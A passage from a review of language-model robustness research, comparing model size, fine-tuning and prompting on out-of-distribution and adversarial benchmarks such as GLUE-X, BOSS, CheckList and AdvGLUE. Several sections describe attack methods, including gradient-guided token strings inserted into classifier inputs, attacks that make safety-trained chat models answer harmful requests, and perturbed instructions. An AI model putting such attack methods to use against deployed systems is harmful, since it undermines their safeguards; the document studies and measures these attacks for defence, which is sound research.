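These results are too fragile to support a trend with model size. For each benchmark, the researchers had only three or four accuracy scores per model, which they rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Their "correlation" is the slope of a line through those points. They warn that a single benchmark strongly influenced the negative result. The data for LLaMA2-7B may also contain a misprint. Its accuracy on the medical set reportedly rose from 14% to 60% with rewriting, but the recall for that result is 16%, and accuracy equals recall in every other result for that set.

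A newer study, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, controls for general accuracy. They fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 models, with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters, on as few as 32 and at most 128 examples from SNLI or MNLI. At many points during training, they tested each model on seven other datasets. These included ANLI and two challenge sets, HANS and PAWS, which target reliance on overlapping words. For each dataset they predicted the score from ID accuracy and kept the difference,

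$$e^{a} = s^{a} - g^{a}(s^{ID}), \qquad \rho^{a,b} = \mathrm{corr}(e^{a}, e^{b})$$

where $s^{a}$ is the score on dataset $a$ and $g^{a}$ is the fitted prediction. A positive $\rho$ means that when a model does better than expected on one dataset, it tends to do so on the other.

Boglioni and colleagues found no general pattern. The same two datasets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and the correlations didn't strengthen with model size. Some of this variation may be noise. The OPT models scored between 49% and 53% on ANLI, where guessing would give 50%, so variation in their scores on that test carries little information.

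The two kinds of robustness can also move in opposite directions in smaller models. When Yuan and colleagues varied model size, training time and the amount of data in ordinary fine-tuning, models that were more accurate on the original comments were also more accurate on most of the toxicity data from new sources, but less accurate on the adversarial AdvCivil set. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that in image models, adversarial robustness conflicted with accuracy during fine-tuning, while OOD accuracy declined only slightly once training had converged, probably from overfitting.

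## Does a larger fine-tuned model hold up better?

Another way to try to improve robustness is to fine-tune a larger model without the regularisers. In most experiments the larger model is more accurate on shifted text, but mainly because it is more accurate on everything. The gap between its accuracy on familiar text and on shifted text is often about as wide as the smaller model's.

### BERT and RoBERTa on new sources

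In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) made an early broad comparison, using seven datasets to fine-tune each model on one source of text and test it on another. Some shifts came from splitting a dataset, for example by restaurant type in Yelp reviews, and others from pairing two datasets, such as SST-2 and IMDb.

Pretraining made the largest difference. On STS-B, the sentence-similarity task, an LSTM, an older kind of network, scored 75.7 on the image captions it had trained on and 38.3 on video captions. The pretrained RoBERTa scored 94.2 and 94.3.

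Model size had a less consistent effect. The table gives scores on the new source, with the change from the familiar source in brackets. The STS-B row averages four pairs of sources, and the Yelp row averages twelve. ReCoRD is a question-answering dataset built from CNN and Daily Mail articles. DistilBERT, with about 66 million parameters, is the smallest of the four models.

| Trained on → tested on | RoBERTa-large | BERT-large | BERT-base | DistilBERT |
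|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → IMDb | 92.8 (−2.8) | 88.3 (−5.3) | 87.5 (−4.4) | – |
| IMDb → SST-2 | 91.0 (−3.4) | 88.6 (−4.3) | 87.6 (−4.3) | – |
| MNLI, telephone calls → letters | 90.0 (+0.4) | 85.1 (+1.0) | 82.3 (+0.9) | 75.6 (−1.9) |
| MNLI, telephone calls → face-to-face talk | 89.4 (−0.2) | 83.2 (−0.8) | 80.8 (−0.7) | 76.0 (−1.4) |
| STS-B, between sources | 86.0 (−5.8) | 78.2 (−11.0) | 79.6 (−8.0) | – |
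| ReCoRD, CNN → Daily Mail | 72.2 (+0.7) | 59.8 (−7.4) | 46.7 (−6.6) | 34.8 (−10.2) |
| ReCoRD, Daily Mail → CNN | 73.0 (0.0) | 65.5 (+4.3) | 51.8 (+3.6) | 43.9 (+7.2) |
| Yelp, between cuisines | 92.2 (−0.9) | 90.9 (−0.9) | 90.5 (−0.8) | 91.6 (+0.6) |

BERT-large scored higher than BERT-base on the new source in every row but one, so it would usually be the better model to deploy. But its score change on the new source was never more than a point better than BERT-base's, and on STS-B it dropped 3 points more. Most of that extra drop came from models trained on headlines and tested on pairs of news sentences, where BERT-large scored 63.6 and BERT-base 69.9.

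RoBERTa-large has the same architecture as BERT-large and is nearly the same size, yet it scored 1 to 12 points higher in every row. Hendrycks and colleagues credit its larger and more varied pretraining data. RoBERTa also trained for longer, so the comparison can't separate the effects of data variety and amount of training, but it shows that pretraining can matter more than tripling a model's size.

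They also warn that distillation can reduce robustness. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one, which is how DistilBERT was made from BERT. On ReCoRD, DistilBERT lost 10.2 points when the text source changed from CNN to the Daily Mail, compared with 6.6 for BERT-base.

That drop is misleading because the Daily Mail questions are harder for these models whichever source they trained on. Keeping the test set fixed and changing the training source gives a fairer comparison. On CNN questions, DistilBERT scored 45.0 after training on CNN and 43.9 after training on the Daily Mail, a drop of 1.1 points. On Daily Mail questions, training on the other source lowered its score by 1.9 points. The average loss is about 1.5 points, roughly the same as for BERT-base and BERT-large. DistilBERT is much less accurate than they are on ReCoRD, but no more sensitive to the change of newspaper.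 It lost slightly more than BERT-base on MNLI and did slightly better on Yelp.

Low confidence on text unlike the training data can also warn users that a model may be wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this by giving SST-2 classifiers unrelated text and flagging low-confidence inputs. When the threshold was set to catch 95% of the unrelated text, it also flagged 42.5% of ordinary reviews for DistilBERT, 33.0% for BERT-base and 30.5% for BERT-large. For RoBERTa, which was the best at classifying text from new sources, the rate was 43.0%, about the same as for DistilBERT.

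### Comparing sizes at equal accuracy

Liu and colleagues (2022) compared five sizes of BERT at equal ID accuracy, which separates the effect of size from that of general accuracy. Larger models always needed fewer labelled examples to reach a given ID accuracy. At equal ID accuracy, they also did better on new sources in sentiment analysis, averaged over the test sets, but size made hardly any difference in NLI and question answering.

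Even in sentiment analysis, larger models had *lower* effective robustness when trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb, the opposite of the average result. The scores from Hendrycks and colleagues' experiment show how this can happen to a model that is more accurate on both datasets. BERT-base's odds of a right answer are about 11.3 to 1 on SST-2 and 7 to 1 on IMDb, so the shift multiplies its odds by about 0.62. If the same factor applied to BERT-large, its 93.6% accuracy on SST-2 would become 90.0% on IMDb. It scored 88.3%, which is better than BERT-base but below this estimate. By the same rough rule, RoBERTa-large should score 93.1%, and it scored 92.8%.

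Liu and colleagues blame the length of IMDb's reviews, since a larger BERT is no better at handling inputs longer than those it was fine-tuned on. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, for example by shortening the reviews.

They also kept the model the same and varied the amount of pretraining data, using versions of RoBERTa pretrained on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens (words or word pieces). More pretraining raised average effective robustness in sentiment analysis and in NLI, where a larger model hadn't helped. In question answering it made no difference on average, but it helped on one set of biomedical questions. All three amounts are small compared with those used for released models, and the benefit may shrink at larger scales.

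A third change was to fine-tune the model to fill in a blank in a short instruction, with its choice of word giving the label, instead of adding a new classification layer. With few training examples this raised average effective robustness, but the advantage disappeared by about 1,000 examples for NLI and 130 for sentiment analysis. Most of the regulariser experiments described above used far more data than that.

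### Nineteen fine-tuned models on GLUE-X

Yang and colleagues compared 21 models on GLUE-X. They prompted two GPT models and fine-tuned the other 19 on GLUE's training sets, all in the same way. The table gives the fine-tuned models' average scores on the new sources, with parameter counts, in millions, in brackets.

| Family | Small | Base or medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA | 65.1 (13) | 67.8 (109) | 74.6 (334) |
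| T5 | 65.4 (61) | 70.1 (223) | 72.8 (738) |
| RoBERTa | – | 68.7 (125) | 71.6 (355) |
| BART | – | 65.9 (139) | 70.4 (406) |
| XLNet | – | 64.6 (117) | 69.7 (360) |
| GPT-2 | 61.2 (124) | 65.0 (355) | 66.5 (774) |
| BERT | 61.9 (66, DistilBERT) | 64.1 (109) | 65.8 (335) |
| ALBERT | – | 65.3 (12) | – |

These are plain averages of the eight task scores. They are 4 to 5 points higher than the averages in the paper's main ranking, where ELECTRA-large has 69.7, but the top seven models are the same and in almost the same order.

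Within each family, the larger model always did better on new sources. Size is a poor predictor across families. RoBERTa-base beat both BERT-large and GPT-2-large, which is six times its size. ALBERT-base, with 12 million parameters, came within half a point of BERT-large. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, which reduces its parameter count, but it still does the computation of a deep network. Training and testing it took 285 GPU-hours, compared with 680 for BERT-large, which has 29 times as many parameters.

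Among the models in the table with 334 to 360 million parameters, scores run from 65.0 for GPT-2-medium to 74.6 for ELECTRA-large, a wider range than the gap between the base and large versions of any family. Yang and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more than size, but much of the apparent effect of architecture is an effect of pretraining, since the families also differ in what text they learned from and what they learned to predict. RoBERTa-large and BERT-large share an architecture and are 5.8 points apart. ELECTRA is an encoder much like BERT, but it is pretrained to spot which words in a text have been replaced. Models of similar size can also differ widely under attack, as DeBERTa-large's lead over RoBERTa-large on AdvGLUE showed.

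Six model families in GLUE-X have both a base and a large version, so comparing the two also shows whether size helps more on new text than on familiar text. The next table gives the average gain, in points, from moving to the large version.

| Task trained on | Gain on familiar text | Gain on new sources | Range across families, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.3 to 4.3 |
| MNLI | 2.3 | 2.4 | 1.6 to 3.1 |
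| QNLI | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.1 to 3.1 |
| RTE | 8.2 | 8.2 | 4.7 to 12.8 |
| MRPC | 1.2 | 2.9 | −1.7 to 10.5 |
| QQP | 0.6 | 3.7 | −0.9 to 10.7 |
| STS-B | 1.2 | 4.0 | 2.1 to 8.6 |
| CoLA | 5.7 | 7.1 | −0.9 to 16.6 |

For sentiment analysis and the three inference tasks, a larger model gains almost as much on new text as on familiar text, so the gap between the two barely changes. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' results on NLI, and with their finding that models trained on SST-2 are an exception to the benefit of size in sentiment analysis.

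The results differ on the paraphrase and similarity tasks. On QQP, the large versions are only 0.6 points better on in-distribution questions but 3.7 points better on out-of-distribution (OOD) data. The OOD average depends heavily on ELECTRA, which gains 10.7 points, while T5 and XLNet each lose a little. The OOD tests for QQP also include entailment data, where the labels mean something different, so part of the gain may not be robustness. STS-B provides the most convincing evidence for larger models because every model family gains at least 2 points.

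A single task can also determine which model ranks first. ELECTRA-large leads T5-large by 1.8 points on average, but most of that lead comes from CoLA, where it scores 37.9 on sentences from school English exams and T5-large scores 26.3. Without CoLA, the lead is 0.4 points.

In GLUE-X, DistilBERT is the least accurate encoder on new sources. It loses 22.8% of its GLUE average when the source changes, compared with 21.9% for BERT-base. Like most of the earlier results, these suggest that distillation lowers accuracy everywhere, and slightly more on unfamiliar text.

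Yang and colleagues also looked at whether better models rely on the words that people consider important. For sentiment analysis, RoBERTa-large had the lowest overlap with human choices of all 19 models, and ELECTRA-small, with 13 million parameters, had the highest. For NLI, RoBERTa-large was near the top. Neither result suggests that larger models succeed by relying more on the words people choose.

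### Basic skills on CheckList

A test set from a new source mixes easy and difficult examples, so a model can do well on it while consistently failing at something simple. CheckList, a method from 2020, tests one skill at a time. There are three kinds of test, shown here with invented examples for the task of spotting duplicate questions:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple cases with a known answer. "What is the capital of Peru?" and "What is the capital of Chile?" are not duplicates.
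- An invariance test makes a harmless edit, such as a typo, and checks that the prediction stays the same.
- A directional test makes an edit that should change the answer, such as replacing the city in one of two matching questions, and checks that the prediction changes.

Gupta and colleagues ran 53 such tests on their 19 fine-tuned models, which range from 60 million to 13 billion parameters. All the models scored about 89% or more on QQP's ordinary test data. Average accuracy on CheckList was lowest, at 51%, for the 125-million-parameter version of OPT, a family of decoders. No model scored above 95% on even half of the tests, and each scored below 60% on 15% to 35% of them. No model scored above 60% on seven of the tests, which covered five different skills.

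Larger models generally did better. The 3-billion- and 11-billion-parameter versions of T5 beat the smaller ones. But in each family the gains levelled off well below a perfect score, and on several individual tests accuracy fell by 10 points from one size to the next. Each family's smallest model already passed many of the tests that its larger models passed. Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned two newer 13-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Tülu 2, but neither did better than the 11-billion version of T5.

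CheckList shows the benefit of size more clearly than QQP's own test set, where the models' scores were close together. It also shows that an ordinary test score is a poor guide to what a model of any size can do. The roughly hundredfold increase from 125 million to 13 billion parameters added some missing skills but left others missing.

Gupta and colleagues' tests on new sources also give a real example of how the gap can mislead. The smallest GPT-2 had the smallest drop on the shift from MNLI to a set of dialogue sentences, with accuracy falling from 81.7% to 66.9%. Its accuracy had less room to fall because it started lower than that of the stronger models, several of which score around 90% on MNLI.

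### What size buys against an attacker

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) ran the most thorough test of how model size affects robustness to attack. They mainly tested ten models from Pythia, a family of decoders, replacing each model's output layer with a classifier, which left between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. All ten were pretrained on the same 300 billion tokens, so they differ almost only in size. The team also tested Qwen2.5, a newer, stronger family, at sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

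The researchers fine-tuned each model on 20,000 examples per task. Two tasks were ordinary classification tasks, finding spam and judging IMDb reviews. Two involved choosing the more helpful or more harmless of two chatbot conversations. The last two, used only for Pythia, were simple rule-based tasks, checking whether two passwords match and picking the longer of two words.

Each attack inserts a short string of meaningless tokens, normally at the end of the text, and leaves the original words unchanged. The weakest tries random strings. The strongest uses the model's gradients to improve the string step by step, so it needs access to the weights. A third builds the string piece by piece using the model's outputs. The score is the attack success rate (ASR).

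Size alone gave uneven protection:

- On IMDb, the strongest attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia and less than 20% of the time against the largest.
- On spam, it succeeded more often against the 6.7-billion-parameter Pythia than against one with 124 million.
- On word length, size made no difference.
- For Qwen2.5, larger models did somewhat better on IMDb and harmlessness, but not on spam and not clearly on helpfulness.

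Spam is the most informative of these because even the smallest Pythia was 98% accurate on ordinary email, so the larger models had almost no advantage in accuracy. A fiftyfold increase in size didn't make the models harder to attack.

Results may differ for other attacks. Howe and colleagues cite a 2024 study of Llama, OPT and T5 models by Yang, Meng and colleagues, which found some improvement with size against an attack that substitutes words. Word substitution is closer to the attacks in AdvGLUE than meaningless strings are.

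The effect of the attacker's effort was much more regular. If $\rho$ is the attack success rate and $\kappa$ is the computation spent on the attack, the results roughly follow

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\log_{10}\kappa + b$$

Multiplying the attacker's computation by ten multiplies the odds of success by $10^a$, where $a$ is the slope. If the slope were 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, this would raise an attack's success rate from 10% to 26%. A single success rate therefore applies to only one amount of computation, and two models can look equally robust at that amount but not at a higher one. Larger Pythia models usually had a smaller slope on the four natural-language tasks, so extra computation helped the attacker less. One exception was the third attack on spam, where larger models had a larger slope.

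### Adversarial training at different sizes

Howe and colleagues then trained the models to resist. Unlike SMART and FreeLB, which shift embeddings, their method trains on text that an attack has really altered:

1. Attack a sample of training texts and add 200 altered examples to a pool.
2. Train on 1,000 examples, drawn partly from the pool and partly from clean data. The sampling favours recent attacks and ones that still cause a high loss.
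3. Repeat with a stronger attack.

The method worked at every model size. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds cut it to below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved. On the spam task, training with only 0.001% of the compute used for pretraining reduced one attack's success rate from 50% to under 10%.

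A large model needed fewer rounds of adversarial training than a small one to reach the same level of robustness, but each round took so much more compute that the total was higher. Adversarially training a small model is therefore more efficient for someone with a fixed amount of compute and an attack they can anticipate. Large models that started with an advantage kept it but didn't extend it.

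Howe and colleagues attacked chat versions of Qwen2.5, which had already had safety training, to make them answer harmful requests. Each model resisted better than the next smaller one. The researchers suggest that size helped because larger models learn more from each safety example, as they did in adversarial training, and that size alone would not have been enough.

### Who pays more, the attacker or the defender?

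Howe and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate after the defender has used a given amount on adversarial training. When they plotted the attacker's computation against the defender's on logarithmic axes, the slope was below 1 for every model size. With a hypothetical slope of 0.5, a defender who quadruples their computation forces the attacker only to double theirs. The attacker therefore gains if both sides keep doubling their computation.

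For any given amount of defence compute, attackers needed more compute to succeed against larger models. Howe and colleagues suggest that, if this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model would take more compute than defending it. This is an extrapolation to models much larger than the small ones covered here.

The slopes compare how fast compute grows, not total compute. The defender trains once, while the attacker must spend compute on each text. A spam filter with a modest defence could therefore still make bulk attacks too expensive, even if a determined attacker can always get a single message through. However, a larger model also uses more compute for every message it classifies, whether or not anyone is attacking.

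These calculations assume that the defender knows the kind of attack in advance. Robustness learned from the strongest attack carried over to the query-based attack about equally well at all model sizes. But when the attacker moved the string to 90% of the way through the text, large Pythia models kept most of their protection on spam, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the string was at the start of the text, none of the models was reliably protected, including the one with 11.6 billion parameters.

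## Can a small fine-tuned model match a large prompted one?

A small fine-tuned model usually matches or beats a much larger prompted one on text from the source it was trained on, but the large model usually does better on adversarial text and text from new sources. Both patterns have exceptions, and some of the best-known comparisons are less fair to the small model than they look.

### DeBERTa against ChatGPT, February 2023

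Wang, Hu and colleagues tested ChatGPT about three months after its release. It had no programming interface yet, so they kept the tests small. They used AdvGLUE's development sets and the third round of ANLI as adversarial tests, and two datasets from 2022 as OOD tests: product reviews from the Indian shopping site Flipkart, and DDXPlus, in which a model picks a disease from a patient's answers to a doctor's questions. The table compares ChatGPT with DeBERTa-large. Lower is better in the first six rows, and higher in the last two.

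| Test | Examples | Measure | DeBERTa-large | ChatGPT | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, adversarial | 148 | errors, % | 66.9 | 39.9 | 50.0 |
| QQP, adversarial | 78 | errors, % | 39.7 | 18.0 | 50.0 |
| MNLI, adversarial | 121 | errors, % | 64.5 | 32.2 | 66.7 |
| QNLI, adversarial | 148 | errors, % | 46.6 | 34.5 | 50.0 |
| RTE, adversarial | 81 | errors, % | 60.5 | 24.7 | 50.0 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 1,200 | errors, % | 69.3 | 55.3 | 66.7 |
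| Flipkart reviews | 331 | F1 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 20.0 |
| DDXPlus diagnosis | 100 | F1 | 4.5 | 20.2 | 4.0 |

Wang, Hu and colleagues call the first six measures attack success rates, which their appendix defines over inputs that the model answered correctly before the attack. But the numbers appear to be plain error rates. ANLI's examples have no unaltered versions, so a success rate can't be computed for them. On QQP, ChatGPT's 18.0% is 14 errors out of 78, and DeBERTa's 39.7% is 31 out of 78. Nearly every other AdvGLUE score in the paper also matches a whole number of errors out of the full test set, which would be unlikely if the denominator varied by model.

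With only 78 examples, the 95% margin of error on the QQP difference is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.180 \times 0.820}{78} + \frac{0.397 \times 0.603}{78}} \approx 0.138$$

or 13.8 points, while the difference itself is 21.8. So ChatGPT's lead on QQP is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. QNLI is closer, with a lead of 12.2 points and a margin of 11.1.

A more serious problem is that this DeBERTa had been fine-tuned on NLI in general, not on each task separately. Wang, Hu and colleagues chose it because they wanted to test models without further training. It got 33.1% of the SST-2 examples and 39.5% of the RTE examples right, both well below chance. In the AdvGLUE paper, a DeBERTa-large fine-tuned for each task scored 57.9% and 78.9% on larger test sets for the same two tasks. It averaged 60.9 over the five tasks, compared with 44.4 for the NLI version and 70.1 for ChatGPT. The test examples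 differ, so the comparison is rough, but ordinary fine-tuning would probably have closed more than half of the gap with ChatGPT.

Two small fine-tuned models outscored ChatGPT on round 3 of ANLI. ChatGPT got 44.7% right, RoBERTa-large with SMART got about 50%, and the DeBERTa-large that Wu and colleagues trained on ANLI and MNLI got 60.4%. Both small models had trained on ANLI's own training examples, so the test was adversarial for them but came from a familiar source.

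Neither of the two models that tied on Flipkart had special training on reviews. The tie is also imprecise, because a score near 60% on 331 reviews has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. A small model trained on reviews might well have won, since T5-large, trained on Amazon reviews, reached 89.3% on Yelp's three-way labels in the BOSS experiments.

DeBERTa's 4.5 on diagnosis is no better than guessing among 50 diseases, which is unsurprising because the model was trained to compare pairs of sentences. ChatGPT's 20.2 is clearly better than guessing but far too low to be useful. For someone building a diagnosis tool, the relevant comparison would have been a small model fine-tuned on DDXPlus, which has about 1.3 million synthetic patients, more than enough for the purpose.

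GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and BLOOM, with 176 billion, have identical scores on seven of the eight tests. This could be a copying error, or both models may have given the same fixed answer throughout each of those tests. Their QQP error rate of 59.0% is exactly what a program would get by always answering "equivalent". In either case, comparing these two models gives no evidence about the effect of size.

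Wang, Hu and colleagues also ran a side test on English-to-Chinese translation, which included small models fine-tuned for that task. They took 30 adversarial English sentences and compared each model's translations with their own using BLEU, a measure of overlapping wording. Two fine-tuned translation models scored 18.1 and 15.2, while ChatGPT scored 26.3 and the related model text-davinci-003 scored 30.6. Thirty sentences is a very small sample, but the small models scored lower on it despite being trained specifically to translate.

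### BOSS: ample training data against size

Yuan and colleagues made a better comparison, because they trained their small models on full training sets for every task. They compared these with two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo, which received an instruction and a few examples from the same training source. The columns for new sources average three out-of-distribution datasets per task.

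| Task | Training source: small | davinci-003 | 3.5-turbo | New sources: small | davinci-003 | 3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 90.9 | 84.6 | 87.8 | 57.5 | 73.7 | 72.5 |
| Toxic comments | 88.6 | 78.2 | 60.2 | 59.6 | 68.3 | 70.4 |
| NLI | 89.4 | 71.2 | 68.1 | 45.5 | 53.2 | 49.5 |
| Finding names | 79.9 | 48.6 | 40.2 | 54.2 | 48.5 | 43.7 |
| Question answering | 93.1 | 82.3 | 82.8 | 50.8 | 60.6 | 55.1 |

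The small fine-tuned model beat both large prompted ones on all five training sources, and its lead at finding names was at least 31 points. On new sources, the large models had higher averages on every task except finding names. Yuan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned small models are the better choice for text from familiar sources and prompted large models for text from new ones.

The individual datasets support this less clearly than the averages do. Of the 15 OOD datasets, text-davinci-003 led the small model on nine and gpt-3.5-turbo on only seven. The small model beat both on all three datasets for finding names, on WANLI (63.3% against 53.3% and 49.5%), on questions about CNN articles (63.8% against 54.8% and 50.4%) and, narrowly, on a dataset of hateful tweets. The large models' averages depend heavily on a few large leads. They scored 74.9% and 77.2% on DynaSent, against the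 small model's 47.4%, and 69.6% and 64.1% on SearchQA, a quiz dataset, against its 37.5%.

BOSS also puts the small model at a disadvantage. Its builders favored datasets on which T5-large did badly, and the small model's scores appear to come from T5-large on every task except named entity recognition. They did not select datasets against the OpenAI models in this way. The comparison therefore shows how much a large model helps on datasets where a particular small model is already known to do badly.

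The toxicity scores are hardly evidence for either side. LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 89.7% on the original comments and 20.2% on AdvCivil, the adversarial set. T0, with 3 billion parameters, scored 10.6% and 80.9%. LLaMA seems to have labeled nearly every comment "not toxic", and T0 nearly every comment "toxic". If so, gpt-3.5-turbo's 80.6% on AdvCivil is no better than a model would get by calling every comment toxic, and the small model's 88.6% on the original comments is no better than it would get by calling none of them toxic. The paper also reports a second set of scores for the small model on this task, which would raise its average on new sources from 59.6 to 63.4.

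Yuan and colleagues both prompted and fine-tuned T5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model. Compared with prompting, fine-tuning raised its average score on new sources from 35.2 to 58.7 for sentiment, from 39.0 to 51.9 for NLI and from 17.9 to 52.9 for question answering. The fine-tuned model also beat gpt-3.5-turbo on NLI. The large gains from fine-tuning the same model complicate the conclusion about prompting, although T5-3B responds unusually badly to prompts.

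### The same model, prompted and fine-tuned

*Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, May 2023) made a controlled comparison of the two methods using seven OPT models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. Each model got 16 labelled examples from MNLI or RTE, either in its prompt or as fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned models kept their original output layer and answered "Yes" or "No", so both methods used the same kind of answer. The paper repeated every test with ten different sets of examples.

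The OOD test was part of HANS, the challenge set that tests whether models rely on overlapping words. The table shows how many percentage points the fine-tuned model was ahead of or behind a prompted one. The middle columns compare models of equal size, and the last two compare each fine-tuned model with the prompted 30-billion-parameter model.

| Fine-tuned model | Same size, RTE | Same size, MNLI | Against prompted 30B, RTE | Against prompted 30B, MNLI |
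|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0 | 0 | −11 | −7 |
| 350 million | +1 | 0 | −9 | −7 |
| 1.3 billion | +2 | +1 | −8 | −5 |
| 2.7 billion | +3 | +1 | −8 | −6 |
| 6.7 billion | +12 | +9 | +2 | +3 |
| 13 billion | +11 | +8 | +3 | +4 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

The fine-tuned 350-million-parameter model trailed the prompted 30-billion-parameter one by 7 to 9 points. This gap seems to come from model size rather than fine-tuning, because in same-size comparisons fine-tuning was about as good as prompting at most sizes and clearly better at two. Results with Pythia models were similar, with fine-tuning level or up to 8 points ahead at equal size.

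Mosbach and colleagues' results make it less likely that fine-tuning itself caused the small model's OOD deficit on BOSS, so BOSS isn't a reason to think that fine-tuning makes a model fragile.

The results are discouraging for small models, though. Below a billion parameters, fine-tuning and prompting perform equally mainly because both do badly on HANS. Increasing the training set from 16 to 128 labelled examples improved the smallest models' accuracy on familiar text, but their out-of-distribution accuracy stayed low. The larger models improved on both.

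The finding may also be specific to models that respond poorly to prompts. OPT has no training in following instructions, and even the 30-billion-parameter version averaged only 61.7% on ordinary RTE when prompted. Newer models are much more accurate when prompted, so fine-tuning has less room to improve them and can do more harm. In the 2025 experiments described earlier, fine-tuning did lower the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash on difficult inference sets.

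Mosbach and colleagues found that OOD accuracy sometimes rose or fell sharply during fine-tuning, while accuracy on familiar text gave little sign of these changes. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 50 labelled examples from the new source were enough to identify the good versions and so decide when to stop training. Accuracy on those 50 had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy on the full set. Anyone who can label 50 examples of the text they expect to encounter can run the same check on a small model.

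### Attacks on the instructions

A prompted model has a weakness that an ordinary fine-tuned classifier lacks, because its answer can depend on how someone words the instruction. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, attacked the instructions and left the texts to classify unchanged. They added typos, synonyms, irrelevant endings and phrasing typical of translated text, and measured the relative loss of performance:

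$$\mathrm{PDR} = 1 - \frac{\text{performance with the altered instruction}}{\text{performance with the original instruction}}$$

The drop rate is the fraction of its accuracy that a model loses, so a fall from 80% to 60% is a drop rate of 0.25. Averaged over 13 datasets, the drop rate was 0.08 for GPT-4, 0.13 for Flan-T5-large (0.8 billion parameters) and 0.18 for ChatGPT. It was much higher for two 13-billion-parameter models, at 0.51 for Llama 2 and 0.69 for Vicuna.

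Flan-T5-large held up about as well as ChatGPT. The difference of 0.05 is small compared with the spread within each model's results, and which model lost more varies by task. On SST-2, Flan-T5-large lost 4% and ChatGPT lost 17%, but on QNLI, Flan-T5-large lost 33% and ChatGPT lost 25%.

GPT-4's score isn't comparable with the other models' scores. Attacking GPT-4 directly would have cost too much, so Zhu and colleagues tested it with instructions they had developed against ChatGPT, and such attacks transfer poorly. When they tried the instructions that most damaged ChatGPT's performance on Flan-T5-large, it lost only about 3% on average, less than GPT-4 did. The two tests used slightly different selections of instructions, but they provide no evidence that GPT-4 was more stable than Flan-T5-large.

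Flan-T5-large is small, but it was prompted in this experiment, not fine-tuned separately for each dataset. Zhu and colleagues suggest that its earlier supervised training on many tasks made it more stable. *PromptRobust* also measures stability, not accuracy. The February 2023 comparison included a model called Flan-T5-L. It made 60 errors on adversarial SST-2 to ChatGPT's 59, but its error rate was 32 points higher than ChatGPT's on RTE and 41 points higher on QQP. Wang, Hu and colleagues list it at 11 billion parameters, which doesn't fit the name, so it may not have been the small version.

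Fine-tuning on one task can further reduce sensitivity to wording. *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) tested three prompt formats for classifying the sentiment of IMDb reviews. Prompted models did about equally well with two formats and differently with the third, which used "good" and "bad" as the answers. After fine-tuning with one format, this difference disappeared. A BERT-style classifier with an added output layer needs no instruction, so it avoids the issue.

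### AdvGLUE scores since 2023

Deniz, Popovic and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on 576 AdvGLUE examples in *aiXamine*, a platform for testing large models. The five development sets that Wang, Hu and colleagues used also total 576 examples. The experiments behind *ROSE*, the selective fine-tuning method described earlier, used four of those sets, leaving out MNLI. Small fine-tuned models can therefore be compared with large prompted ones. The table shows accuracy in percent, and its last column averages the four tasks other than MNLI.

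| Model | SST-2 | QQP | QNLI | RTE | MNLI | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, ordinary fine-tuning | – | – | – | – | – | 55.5 |
| RoBERTa-large, SMART | – | 50.9 | – | – | – | 60.0 |
| RoBERTa-large, ROSE | – | – | – | – | – | 64.3 |
| ChatGPT, February 2023 | 60.1 | 82.1 | 65.5 | 75.3 | 67.8 | 70.8 |
| GPT-4o | 66.2 | 71.8 | 77.0 | 90.1 | 50.4 | 76.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67.6 | 75.6 | 69.6 | 87.7 | 77.7 | 75.1 |
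| DeepSeek Chat | 63.5 | 75.6 | 79.1 | 91.4 | 74.4 | 77.4 |
| Grok 3 | 79.7 | 75.6 | 75.0 | 90.1 | 53.7 | 80.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 53.4 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 81.5 | 56.2 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 40.5 | 39.7 | 50.0 | 48.2 | 27.3 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 23.0 | 29.5 | 23.7 | 56.8 | 14.1 | 33.2 |

The four large commercial models in the *aiXamine* rows lead ordinary RoBERTa-large by 20 to 25 points and the best regularised version by 11 to 16. AdvGLUE uses examples selected because RoBERTa misclassified them, which inflates the gap but probably doesn't account for all of it. SMART's gain of 4.5 points closes less than a quarter of the gap to GPT-4o.

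The prompt can matter as much as the model. On MNLI, GPT-4o scored 17 points lower than the version of ChatGPT from two years earlier, on what appear to be the same 121 examples. Wang, Hu and colleagues asked for "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction", while Deniz and colleagues asked for "yes", "maybe" or "no". The different wording seems a more likely cause of the gap than a decline in the models.

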